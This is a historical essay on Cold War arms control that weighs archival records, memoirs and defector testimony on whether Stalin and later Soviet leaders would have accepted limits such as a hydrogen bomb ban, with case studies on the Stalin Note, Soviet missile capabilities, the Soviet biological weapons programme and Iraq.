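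Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, and by 1990 few could accuse him of defending the Soviet government. But in 1949 he was a young theorist with no part in political decisions, so he was inferring what Stalin and Beria would have done from what he knew of them. Believing that nothing could have prevented the bomb may also have made it easier for him to live with having built it. His judgement is still persuasive about a unilateral American halt, because it would have given Stalin a chance to get ahead and no reason to stop.

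It is less persuasive about the mutual ban that Fermi and Rabi had in mind. Stalin could have suspected a trick in that too, but his scientists could have continued their theoretical work, and an American test would have freed him to carry out his own. An American deception would have endangered him less than if he had simply copied American restraint. But the same terms would have made it easy to sign the ban while planning to break it.

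The other well-known witness is Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the 1946 talks on atomic energy and later became foreign minister. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes him as saying about forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up building his own atomic bomb. Gromyko added in his next sentence that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". People who cite Gromyko as proof that Stalin would have refused any restraint tend to leave that sentence out.

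The second sentence gives a reason for the first, and that reason makes the testimony less useful to both sides of the argument. Gromyko was talking about the atomic bomb, which the United States already had and would have kept. In 1949 neither country had a hydrogen bomb, so Stalin would not have been forgoing a weapon that Truman had. But a ban on it would have left the American atomic arsenal in place, and Stalin might have objected for that reason.

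The talks concerned the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority sole control over atomic energy and enforcement powers that no country could veto. Stalin suspected that the Americans wanted to preserve their atomic monopoly. A 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books concludes that the plan would have been unacceptable to Stalin even without the ban on vetoes.

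In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, warned that the Soviet position in the talks was weak because the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled Stalin to suggest calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the system of the UN Security Council. Stalin cabled his agreement two days later, adding only that inspections for general arms reductions should be separate, since those would be temporary and atomic controls would be permanent.

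This was a smaller concession than it looks, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. In August 1945, Stalin had also begun a crash programme to build the bomb. The Wilson Center account therefore warns against inferring that he and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They had good reason to offer an attractive alternative in public, since it would deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. But the cables do not show that they would have refused every limit. A review of Bundy's book *Danger and Survival*, also in The New York Review of Books, notes that the United States never seriously considered a more modest deal that would have let the Soviet Union build some atomic bombs and limited the number on both sides.

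None of this evidence concerns an offer like the one Fermi and Rabi wanted to make.

| Evidence | What it is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet research from 1948 | Stalin's response to a supposed American programme | His response to a mutual ban |
| Sakharov's *Memoirs* | A unilateral American halt under Stalin | A ban that each side could check by detecting tests |
| Gromyko's statement | Giving up the atomic bomb while Truman kept his | Forgoing a weapon that neither side had |
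| The cables of 1946 | International control of all atomic energy | A ban on one kind of test, without inspectors |

### How Stalin might have answered

Stalin would probably have refused a test ban, or attached a condition that Truman could not accept, mainly because the Americans had a lead in atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. A single hydrogen bomb could cause as much destruction as many atomic bombs, so it must have been especially attractive to the side with the smaller stockpile. In 1948, when the talks turned to quotas on atomic production, Soviet delegates received instructions that quotas were useless unless atomic weapons were also prohibited. Stalin could easily have responded to a proposed hydrogen bomb ban in the same way, by demanding that the Americans also destroy their atomic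 bombs.

Stalin's bargaining habits also suggest that he would have refused. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes how Stalin feared that the United States would use the bomb to extract concessions and adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". This made him less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. He might have seen an American invitation to renounce the hydrogen bomb as more pressure of the same kind.

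The Korean War would have made an agreement harder still. On 30 January 1950, the day before Truman's announcement, Stalin let the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung know that he was now willing to help him attack the South. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more to this decision than the Soviet bomb did. The decision still shows that Stalin was ready to support an expansionist war when an American offer would have reached him. The war began in June, so a ban signed that spring would have had to last through it.

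Stalin also had reasons to accept. A ban would have stopped the United States, a richer rival, from getting the hydrogen bomb first, as it eventually did. It would have brought no foreign inspectors into the country. By signing, he would also have given up very little at the time, because his scientists were years away from a test and could have kept working. For the same reason, Washington could have learned little from his signature about whether he meant to comply.

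### Who would have had to keep the ban?

*In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's history of scientists and the superbomb, opens by quoting a common argument against restraint, that if the weapon was possible, nobody could prevent it and people could at most delay it by some years. A delay of a few years could have made a great difference, because Stalin died on 5 March 1953.

Soviet scientists were not ready to test their Layer Cake until 12 August 1953, five months after Stalin died. Even if he had signed a ban in 1950 intending to break it, his successors would probably have decided whether to do so. Sakharov's judgement about Stalin and Beria only partly applies to that decision, since Beria's colleagues arrested him in June.

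The new leaders did approve the August test. According to Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), Georgi Malenkov, Nikita Khrushchev and Molotov accused Beria of arranging it without telling the government, and then authorised it themselves. But the United States had tested Mike nine months earlier, so the Soviet leaders' approval is poor evidence of what they would have done if a ban had been in force and the Americans had kept it.

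Some Soviet leaders soon became frightened of the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 Malenkov said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, and several colleagues wrote an article on the danger of atomic war. Malenkov's rivals blocked its publication and made Malenkov retract his statement. Khrushchev attacked him for the statement again in January 1955, but by that summer Khrushchev held much the same view. At the Geneva summit in July, the defence minister, Marshal Georgi Zhukov, told President Eisenhower that he personally favoured getting rid of atomic and hydrogen weapons.

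This is the best evidence for York's hope that later leaders might have made an agreement work. It also shows how divided they were. Molotov told the Central Committee that a communist should talk about the destruction of the bourgeoisie, not of civilisation. Khrushchev's change of position suggests that he had attacked Malenkov at least partly to gain power. Any leader who defended a test ban in 1953 could have been attacked in the same way.

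The evidence also dates from after the first hydrogen bomb tests. Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote their article within weeks of the 15-megaton American test, and Zhukov spoke to a president who had read a report on Mike. A successful ban would have prevented the explosions that alarmed these men. Without those explosions, Malenkov and Khrushchev might have feared the weapon less and had less reason to keep a promise Stalin had made.

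## What can opened archives show, and what do they leave out?

Until the late 1980s, Western historians of the Soviet bomb had little except official Soviet statements and what the American government published about Soviet weapons. Then Soviet archives began to open. Files from former rivals have since overturned several firm beliefs, but most of those files are about what the rival was building, and few are about what limits it would have accepted.

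### Which records count for most

The best record of a government's willingness to accept restraint is its secret instructions to its negotiators, especially if they specify how far to retreat when the other side objects. A cabinet that authorises a fallback position knows that the other side may accept it. The table ranks the main kinds of record by how much they can prove about willingness.

| Record | What it can prove | Main weakness |
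|---|---|---|
| Instructions to negotiators | Which terms the government was ready to accept | Officials write them only when they expect talks |
| Minutes of leaders' private discussions | Why they favoured or opposed an agreement, and who won the argument | Speakers may say what the leader wants to hear |
| Internal estimates of the other side | What officials told their leaders to expect | The leaders may not have believed them |
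| Production plans | How much the government meant to build | It might have built less under an agreement |
| Weapon counts and test results | What it had built and how well it worked | The reason could be fear, ambition or technical trouble |

The value of a recorded statement also depends on its audience. In April 1947 Stalin told the American politician Harold Stassen that the Soviet Union and the capitalist countries could cooperate if both wished to. *Pravda* printed the record the next month, so he may have been speaking to its readers. The diary of the Bulgarian communist leader Georgi Dimitrov is better evidence of what Stalin thought. It records that in September 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, told Dimitrov privately that Stalin ruled out a new war in the near future and that Western talk of one was blackmail.

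An estimate in a leader's files does not prove that he believed it. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British report that correctly concluded an atomic bomb was feasible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that Beria suspected a trap because the material from his British spies seemed too good. Someone who found only the report might wrongly conclude that Soviet leaders had known since 1941 that the bomb would work.

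### Germany's atomic project

American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, sent the Alsos mission into Europe with the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The following April the mission reached Haigerloch, where Werner Heisenberg's group had built a small experimental reactor that never sustained a chain reaction.

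In 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. On 6 August the prisoners heard on the BBC that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Once he did, he was unsure how much fissile material such a bomb would need. The recordings are unusually good evidence because the speakers did not know anyone was listening, although they were already working out how to explain their failure to each other.

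Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. By comparison, according to Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people, including uranium miners, were working on the Soviet bomb in some way in 1951. When Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious. From then on, Germany made little effort to build a bomb, while the United States raced to build one first.

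This settles how hard Germany was racing, but it doesn't show that Germany would have accepted restraint. The recordings also leave open why the scientists got no further. The writer Thomas Powers believes that Heisenberg knew how to calculate the amount of material a bomb needed and hid it from the government. Others think he never worked it out. Holloway describes a position in between, in which Heisenberg was not eager to build the bomb and so did not make the effort. None of these explanations requires that Hitler preferred a world without atomic weapons. If his physicists had promised him a bomb within a year, he would presumably have wanted it.

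After the war, Heisenberg suggested that when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, he had hoped physicists on both sides might agree not to build the bomb. In 2002 the Niels Bohr Archive released letters that Bohr had drafted to Heisenberg but never sent. In them, Bohr recalled getting the firm impression that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Bohr wrote the drafts more than fifteen years after the meeting, so they do not prove that his memory was more accurate than Heisenberg's. But even by Heisenberg's account, he was speaking for himself and could not have committed his government to anything.

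### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought Moscow could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. American satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

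In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Robert McNamara, who had become Kennedy's defence secretary in 1961, said that the United States would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal if it had had more accurate information about planned Soviet forces. He didn't think the decision had been unjustified at the time. The Soviet Union had the factories to build a large force, and nobody in Washington could be sure that it would not build one, so the United States had to insure itself.

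McNamara's admission was that he lacked information about what Moscow was planning, which satellites could not photograph. Satellite photographs had corrected the count of Soviet missiles by the autumn of 1961, yet the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The low count is also weak evidence of whether Khrushchev would have accepted a limit. His first intercontinental missile was expensive, needed an enormous launch site and took hours to prepare, so he built only a few and waited for something better. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, gives figures from Soviet files showing that the Soviet Union had at least 1,254 intercontinental missiles by 1970. Some of that growth was probably a response to the American build-up. But a freeze at 1961 numbers would have left the Soviet Union far behind, and Khrushchev could have refused it even if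 he wanted only security.

### The window of vulnerability

In the 1970s American fears shifted from how many missiles the Soviet Union had to what they could destroy. From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed missiles that each carried several warheads and could aim them at separate targets. By 1981 American officials estimated that Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force by sending two warheads at each silo, and that the figure would reach about 90 per cent by the middle of the decade. The United States would not have comparable new missiles until later in the 1980s. Those who feared this interval called it a "window of vulnerability". Many of them also believed that Moscow was building its missiles to fight and win a nuclear war.

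Podvig checked these beliefs against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers fill ten boxes at the Hoover Institution in California and include copies of official documents and notes he took at the time.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the improved missiles deployed from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
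| Pressure that the strongest silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 pounds per square inch |
| Warheads on intercontinental missiles | About 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned for the early 1980s, then no increase |

The accuracy figures give the radius within which half the warheads would land, so a smaller number is better. Modest differences in this figure matter a great deal. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. By the standard formula, its chance of doing so is:

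1 − 0.5^((300 ÷ accuracy)²)

With an accuracy of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two have an 86 per cent chance. An attack on 1,000 silos with two warheads each would leave about 140. With an accuracy of 400 metres, the chances fall to 32 and 54 per cent, and about 460 silos would be left. These figures ignore missiles that fail to launch. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union had only barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. Even his figures may overstate the missiles' accuracy, because they come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres, while a missile would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres to reach an American silo.

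A government might want a first-strike force and fail to build one, so Podvig also looks at which projects Moscow favoured. It spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles, electronics that could survive radiation, and radars that would warn of an attack. In the late 1970s it was also developing a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate, but it did not deploy it. That decision is the strongest evidence here that Moscow was not planning to strike first. A government with such a plan would still want its remaining missiles to survive retaliation, but it would hardly have given up a weapon so well suited to destroying silos.

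Interviews with former Soviet officials in the early 1990s supported the same conclusion. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviet high command thought the Americans were preparing a first strike, because American silos had relatively little protection and stood close together. However, Kataev was one of those interviewed, so the interviews are not completely independent of his papers.

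The Kataev papers therefore settle how capable the Soviet force was, and they are strong evidence that it was meant for retaliation. They give less support to the idea that Soviet leaders would have accepted restraint. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry and the lack of any mechanism for containing military programmes. The government chose three different new missiles largely to satisfy the bureaus that had designed them and to save money on converting old silos. Leaders who could not turn down a design bureau might have found it just as hard to sign a treaty that closed one. Alternatively, a treaty might have given them the excuse they needed to turn the bureaus down.

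The production plan gives a better idea of which limits Moscow would have accepted. If Moscow meant to stop at about 6,500 warheads, it could have accepted a ceiling of 7,000 without changing its plans. The Americans who forecast 10,000 assumed that Moscow would not comply with SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting strategic weapons, and they were wrong about what it intended to build. But accepting a ceiling of 7,000 would have shown very little willingness to hold back. A proposal to stop at 3,000, roughly the number deployed by 1979, would have tested that willingness, and the plan does not show how Moscow would have responded.

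### Stalin's offer on Germany

In March 1952 the Soviet Union sent identical notes to the United States, Britain and France, proposing talks on a peace treaty with a united Germany. The country would have its own army but could not join any alliance, and it would have to accept the loss of its eastern territories. GHDI's *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty*, from an online collection of German historical documents, adds that all foreign troops would have left. The West would have given up its plan to rearm West Germany as an ally, and Stalin would have put communist rule in East Germany at risk. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner, reported in a telegram reproduced by GHDI that Germans tended to treat the note as a serious offer of unity. The two sides exchanged notes until September, but the West declined to explore the offer and no conference took place.

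The historian Rolf Steininger published British and American files on the episode in 1985. In a later review, *Rezension Peter Ruggenthaler (Hrsg.), Stalins großer Bluff* (Steininger, 2008), he again argues that the Western governments concluded, after some hesitation, that the note was meant seriously, but did not want a neutral Germany because they considered it too risky. After a second Soviet note in April seemed to allow free elections, Secretary of State Dean Acheson considered proposing four-power talks to test Moscow's intentions. Officials even had November 1952 in mind for the elections. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, objected, and the talks never happened. Steininger thinks the West missed the chance to find out whether Germany could have been reunited, though he does not claim to know that it could.

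Steininger's own evidence weakens the stronger claim that Stalin's offer was a missed opportunity in Larson's sense. If the Western governments preferred a divided Germany with its western half in their alliance, the offer probably doesn't qualify even if it was sincere, because only one side would have wanted an agreement on neutrality.

Soviet files have made his sincerity harder to believe in. Gerhard Wettig, the first historian to see the Foreign Ministry's papers on the note, concluded in 1993 that Moscow had wanted to turn Germans against Adenauer and the Western powers. Ruggenthaler (2007), in *Stalins großer Bluff*, used the files of Vyacheslav Molotov, who oversaw foreign policy for the Politburo, and reconstructed how the idea arose:

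- In February 1951 the East German leader Walter Ulbricht suggested that Moscow propose a neutral Germany in order to expose the American "warmongers".
- The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, judged that the three Western powers would oppose neutrality in any case.
- Soviet spies were reading French diplomatic telegrams, which gave the Kremlin good reason to expect a refusal.
- A week before the note went out, Andrei Gromyko, then deputy foreign minister, recommended it as a way to make things more difficult for the Western powers and Adenauer's government.

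Ruggenthaler adds that Stalin could have shown good faith by making concessions over Austria, which the four powers also occupied, but did not. He also finds that the East German leaders were planning an army before the West replied to Stalin's offer. Some historians had thought Stalin turned to an East German army only after the offer failed.

Steininger accepts that the documents are important but thinks Ruggenthaler makes too much of them. The note would have made things difficult for the West whether it was sincere or not, so Gromyko's remark fits either view. Moscow had little reason to make concessions on Austria, since the Western proposal asked it to withdraw without reparations and did not mention neutrality. And if East German leaders feared that Stalin might trade them away, they had good reason to press for an army quickly.

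The intelligence from Paris weakens the note as evidence of Stalin's willingness, but it does not prove that he was insincere. If he was confident of a refusal, he risked almost nothing by sending the note, so he might have sent it whether or not he wanted a neutral Germany. Turginov's *On The Western Powers' Policy Regarding the German Question*, a top-secret Soviet report on the Western governments' positions in September 1952, pays particular attention to Western public opinion. The Soviet government would have had reason to watch public opinion whether the exchange was propaganda or a serious offer. On balance, Ruggenthaler's evidence makes it more likely that Stalin expected to keep East Germany. According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*, most historians now agree with Adenauer that Stalin wanted to blame the West for Germany's division.

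Better evidence would be instructions telling Soviet delegates what to concede on elections and on the powers of an all-German government. Moscow would have had to write them for Acheson's conference. Because the West refused to test the offer, historians lack the documents that might have shown whether the refusal was right.

### Two verdicts from the same files

The release of more documents has not ended the argument. After Wettig's article, two historians wrote that the long dispute could be regarded as settled. Ruggenthaler's publisher said the same in 2007, and so did the abstract of a Polish article on his findings, *Wielki blef Stalina* (2009). Steininger replied that the dispute was by no means over.

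*Die Stalin-Note vom 10. März 1952* (Zarusky, Loth and colleagues, 2002) printed the main Foreign Ministry papers with three commentaries. Wilfried Loth thinks the offer was serious, while Hermann Graml and Wettig, using the same papers, think it was not. Both sides can quote Mikhail Gribanov, who headed the ministry's German department. In February 1951 he asked for a commission of senior experts to draft a peace treaty, because it was necessary to take "a step forward" and not just repeat old proposals. Loth argues that nobody needs such a commission to write propaganda. But in January Gribanov had recommended a different proposal, on demilitarising Germany, partly because Moscow would win a political victory in the eyes of the world even if the West rejected it.

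The two papers do not contradict each other, because a diplomat can hope for an agreement and also plan to profit from a refusal. The Norwegian historian Stein Bjørnstad, whose research in the Russian archives was probably the most extensive before 2002, concluded that the Soviet leaders had not decided whether the note was an offer or propaganda. The Western refusal then made the decision unnecessary. If he is right, in March 1952 Stalin may have had no settled preference for historians to discover.

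Historians disagree in a similar way about the Cold War as a whole. In *We Now Know* (1997), John Lewis Gaddis used newly available communist sources to argue that some kind of cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ran the Soviet Union. Melvyn Leffler replied in *The Cold War: What Do "We Now Know"?* (1999) that the new evidence showed Stalin to be a cautious ruler without a master plan, who worried above all about his borders and about a revived Germany and Japan.

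Gaddis and Leffler drew on much the same translations and specialist studies, and agree on many facts. Neither thinks Stalin had a timetable for conquest or doubts his brutality. They differ over what might have satisfied him. A document in which Stalin worries about German rearmament fits Leffler's view, because American policy could have eased or deepened that worry. It also fits Gaddis's view, because he thinks Stalin could feel secure only by making everyone else insecure. To choose between these views, we would need to know how Stalin reacted when someone offered to remove a particular threat, and few documents deal with that.

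Historians who interpret the evidence in the same way can still disagree because they started with different views. Suppose one gives Stalin a 0.2 chance of being willing to accept some limit and another gives him 0.6. They then read a new batch of files that is 1.5 times as likely if he was willing as if he was not. The first historian should move to 0.27 and the second to 0.69, so they still disagree about whether he was probably willing. To reach agreement, they would need much stronger evidence, such as a signed instruction to accept a limit.

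### Who decides what historians can see?

Access to Russian archives has varied by ministry, by decade and sometimes by historian. In the 1994 bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, Holloway wrote that the Foreign Ministry and Communist Party archives were partly open but the most important nuclear collections were closed, and that he obtained some documents only through Russian colleagues. The KGB had given a Moscow institute about 300 pages on atomic espionage, and the institute prepared most of them for its journal in 1992. The Ministry of Atomic Power had the issue withdrawn, saying that two of the documents might breach the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons. President Boris Yeltsin later set up a commission to declassify more of this history, and by 2018 Holloway considered the sources up to the mid-1950s very extensive. He thought the additional sources would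 have changed some details of his book but not the basic story.

Genuine documents can mislead if someone has chosen them for a purpose. The pages the KGB released flattered it by showing how much the Soviet physicists owed to its spies. Innocent selection can mislead too. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a collection of declassified American estimates, omits Soviet naval forces and civil defence to save space, and it gives less attention to the 1960s and 1970s because earlier collections had covered them. A reader who used only that volume would get a lopsided idea of what the agency had believed.

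Ruggenthaler's account of his own research shows how much can remain hidden in an archive that is officially open. In the 1990s only selected Russian scholars could see Molotov's files, which became available again in 2004. About 200 of Stalin's files, many of them containing key documents, were still secret in 2007. Most of the ones historians could read were finished papers, with few traces of the discussion behind them. The Foreign Ministry did not let researchers see its catalogues, so they had to accept the files its archivists chose. The party archive had opened a series of especially secret Politburo decisions, but the copies it supplied omitted whatever was still classified.

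Political events have since made research harder. In 2014 a Russian government commission extended the secrecy of many Soviet security-service records by thirty years. Ukraine opened its KGB archives by law in 2015, but files in Kyiv seldom show what the Politburo thought about an American offer. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, few Western historians have been able or willing to work in Moscow, so they depend more on copies already abroad, such as the Kataev papers and the translations that the Wilson Center in Washington collected over three decades. Even those are not completely safe. In 2025 President Trump ordered drastic cuts to the Wilson Center, and its translation of the report by Turginov is now on a University of Maryland website.

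All this makes it risky to argue from a missing document. The Russian historian Vladimir Volkov concluded that nobody would ever find Stalin's real motives on Germany in the archives, because the relevant documents did not exist. Ruggenthaler points out that Volkov had seen only one of Molotov's files, and it was about Yugoslavia. A historian who finds no Soviet plan for a mutual ban on some weapon should first ask how many of the files likely to contain one were open.

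### What nobody wrote down

Archives can't show what was never written down, and the Politburo kept no minutes of its meetings in Stalin's last years. According to an afterword to the memoirs of Vladimir Semyonov, the senior Soviet diplomat in East Berlin, many Politburo members thought the 1952 note was too risky. Supposedly, Semyonov guaranteed that the West would refuse it, and Stalin warned that he would punish those responsible if the plan went wrong. The story fits Ruggenthaler's theory well, but he could find no record of the meeting it describes.

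A cautious or secretive leader may also avoid putting his intentions on paper. American investigators found no formal plan in Iraqi records for reviving the country's banned weapons, but that alone does not show that Saddam Hussein had no intention of reviving them. An official's files can also break off when he falls from favor. Molotov's stop in the autumn of 1952, when Stalin turned on him, and resume only after Stalin's death. Historians who rely on them therefore lack their best source for the months in which the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb.

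Opened archives are most useful where governments negotiated, because negotiations produce instructions, drafts and reports of what the other side said. They are least useful where nobody made an offer, though that is when people most want to know how the rival would have replied. The best evidence in such a case would be a reply that the rival's officials drafted in advance because they expected the offer. Historians have not yet found such a draft for the ban that Fermi and Rabi suggested.

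## How far can defectors and former officials be trusted?

If historians find no record of how a rival would have answered an offer, they can still ask people who served the rival. These witnesses often remember things that nobody would have put in the minutes. In 1972 Soviet leaders attended an exercise simulating a nuclear war in which an American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. The National Security Archive published the story in 2009.

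Witnesses can also explain who really made the decisions. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov formally ran the Soviet General Staff in the early 1980s. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records General Gelii Batenin's memory of sitting with Ogarkov's deputy, Sergei Akhromeev, when Ogarkov telephoned to ask about a decision he had heard about from someone else. The defence minister disliked Ogarkov and was dealing with Akhromeev instead. A historian with only an organisation chart might therefore look for the Soviet view of a treaty in Ogarkov's papers rather than Akhromeev's.

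People who are content with a government rarely flee it, so defectors tend to think badly of the one they left, while officials who stayed may still want to defend it. Most in both groups know only their own part of the system. Sakharov, for instance, knew how the Soviet hydrogen bomb worked but not how the Politburo made decisions. A defector may also need asylum or money, and the people questioning him may have a theory they want him to confirm.

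Suppose country A asks a defector from country B whether B's leaders would have kept a treaty. People who hate B's government are the most likely to leave, so suppose he would say no with probability 0.9 if B was unwilling to accept restraint, and 0.7 even if it was willing. If he says no, A should lower its belief that B was willing only from 0.40 to 0.34. If he says yes, A should raise it to 0.67. A statement that goes against the witness's bias is much stronger evidence than one that fits it.

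### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever Moscow did. His advisers thought the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, so the United States stood to lose little if Moscow exploited its restraint. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

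The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It began a massive expansion at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review from the Federation of American Scientists. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Another review, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the programme's total staff at 65,000, including scientists, engineers and support staff.

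In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 a group of them toured the United States and repeated this explanation to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The officials' story lasted for over a decade because foreigners could not visit the city and question the families.

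The first important defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In 1989 he went to France on business and defected to Britain. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was hiding an offensive programme much larger than the West had supposed. The British and American governments raised this privately with Gorbachev and did not publicise it. The arms control specialist Raymond Zilinskas notes that a British newspaper first named Pasechnik in 1994.

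Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was Biopreparat's first deputy head. By his own account, he helped deceive the British and American experts who visited its sites in 1991. He left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in the book *Biohazard* (1999).

Later research has confirmed the two men's main claim. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) wrote the first broad history of the Soviet effort, *The Soviet biological weapons program*. They could draw on defectors and also on some scientists who had stayed in Russia and begun to describe their secret work. These scientists were not seeking asylum and risked annoying their government, so their accounts are good evidence that the defectors had not invented the programme.

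Some of Alibek's other claims are much weaker. He said that the Soviet army had used tularemia, a disease carried by rodents, against German troops during the Second World War. Alibek was born in 1950 and based this on records he had read as a student. In 2001 Eric Croddy and Sarka Krčálová argued in *Military Medicine* that a natural outbreak could explain the cases. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* cites Alibek on the same outbreak, so it isn't independent evidence for his claim. His account of the 1979 Sverdlovsk accident was also second-hand, since he was working elsewhere at the time. He was a much better witness to Biopreparat's work in the 1980s, when he helped run it.

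Neither defector could establish how far Soviet leaders controlled the programme they had started. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that Gorbachev tried to end it, but that the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded. If an official in Moscow had told a foreign government in 1990 that Gorbachev wanted to comply, he might have told the truth and still misled it about whether the country would.

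### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

The Soviet programme is the standard example of a country exploiting its rival's restraint. But some of the people in it later said they had believed the United States was secretly cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed this, their violation is weaker evidence that they would have refused a ban they could verify.

Soviet leaders had some reason to believe that the American biological weapons programme had continued in secret after 1969. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that American intelligence operatives convinced them of this by spreading false stories. Soviet officials then appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were making one. The two historians say only that the deception "may have led to" the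 massive expansion of the anthrax programme. Without inspections, Soviet leaders had no good way to discover that the stories were false. Alibek wrote that he believed in an American programme until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found nothing.

The belief that the Americans were cheating cannot explain the whole programme, though, because it began over forty years before Nixon's announcement. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who stayed in Russia, described another motive in his memoirs. The molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership that modern genetics could produce new weapons, which also brought money to a science that Soviet ideology had held back for decades. The programme also continued in some form after Alibek and his colleagues had seen the American laboratories. And it is convenient for participants to remember believing that the Americans were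 cheating, because it makes a deliberate violation look like self-defence.

American disinformation probably made part of the programme larger, but it probably did not cause Moscow to cheat. A convention with inspections would have made both cheating and false suspicion harder. The defectors' accounts don't show whether Soviet leaders would have signed one in 1972, because neither man took part in the decision.

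### Iraq

Iraq's government disarmed but could not convince its enemies that it had. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and said economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. Iraq disarmed because of this pressure, not in exchange for restraint by its enemies, but the case is still useful for checking what witnesses said, because investigators could search the country after American troops occupied it.

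General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. Twelve days later, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, UN inspectors were led to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family, where they saw more than a hundred trunks and boxes, many of them full of documents on the programmes.

The inspectors questioned Kamel in Amman on 22 August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records him saying that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical ones himself. He said that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons. But he also said that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for missiles, and that a special guard force was hiding two launchers and computer disks about the nuclear programme. When an inspector asked why Iraq had kept launchers without missiles,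 Kamel answered that they were the first step back to production.

He was less sure about dates. He first said that Iraq destroyed the biological weapons after inspections began, then before the inspectors arrived, and then in the month they came. The inspectors told him they could find no traces of the destruction. He also warned them that Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left Iraq, was "a professional liar". Hamza later became a prominent witness in the United States for the view that Saddam was rebuilding his nuclear programme.

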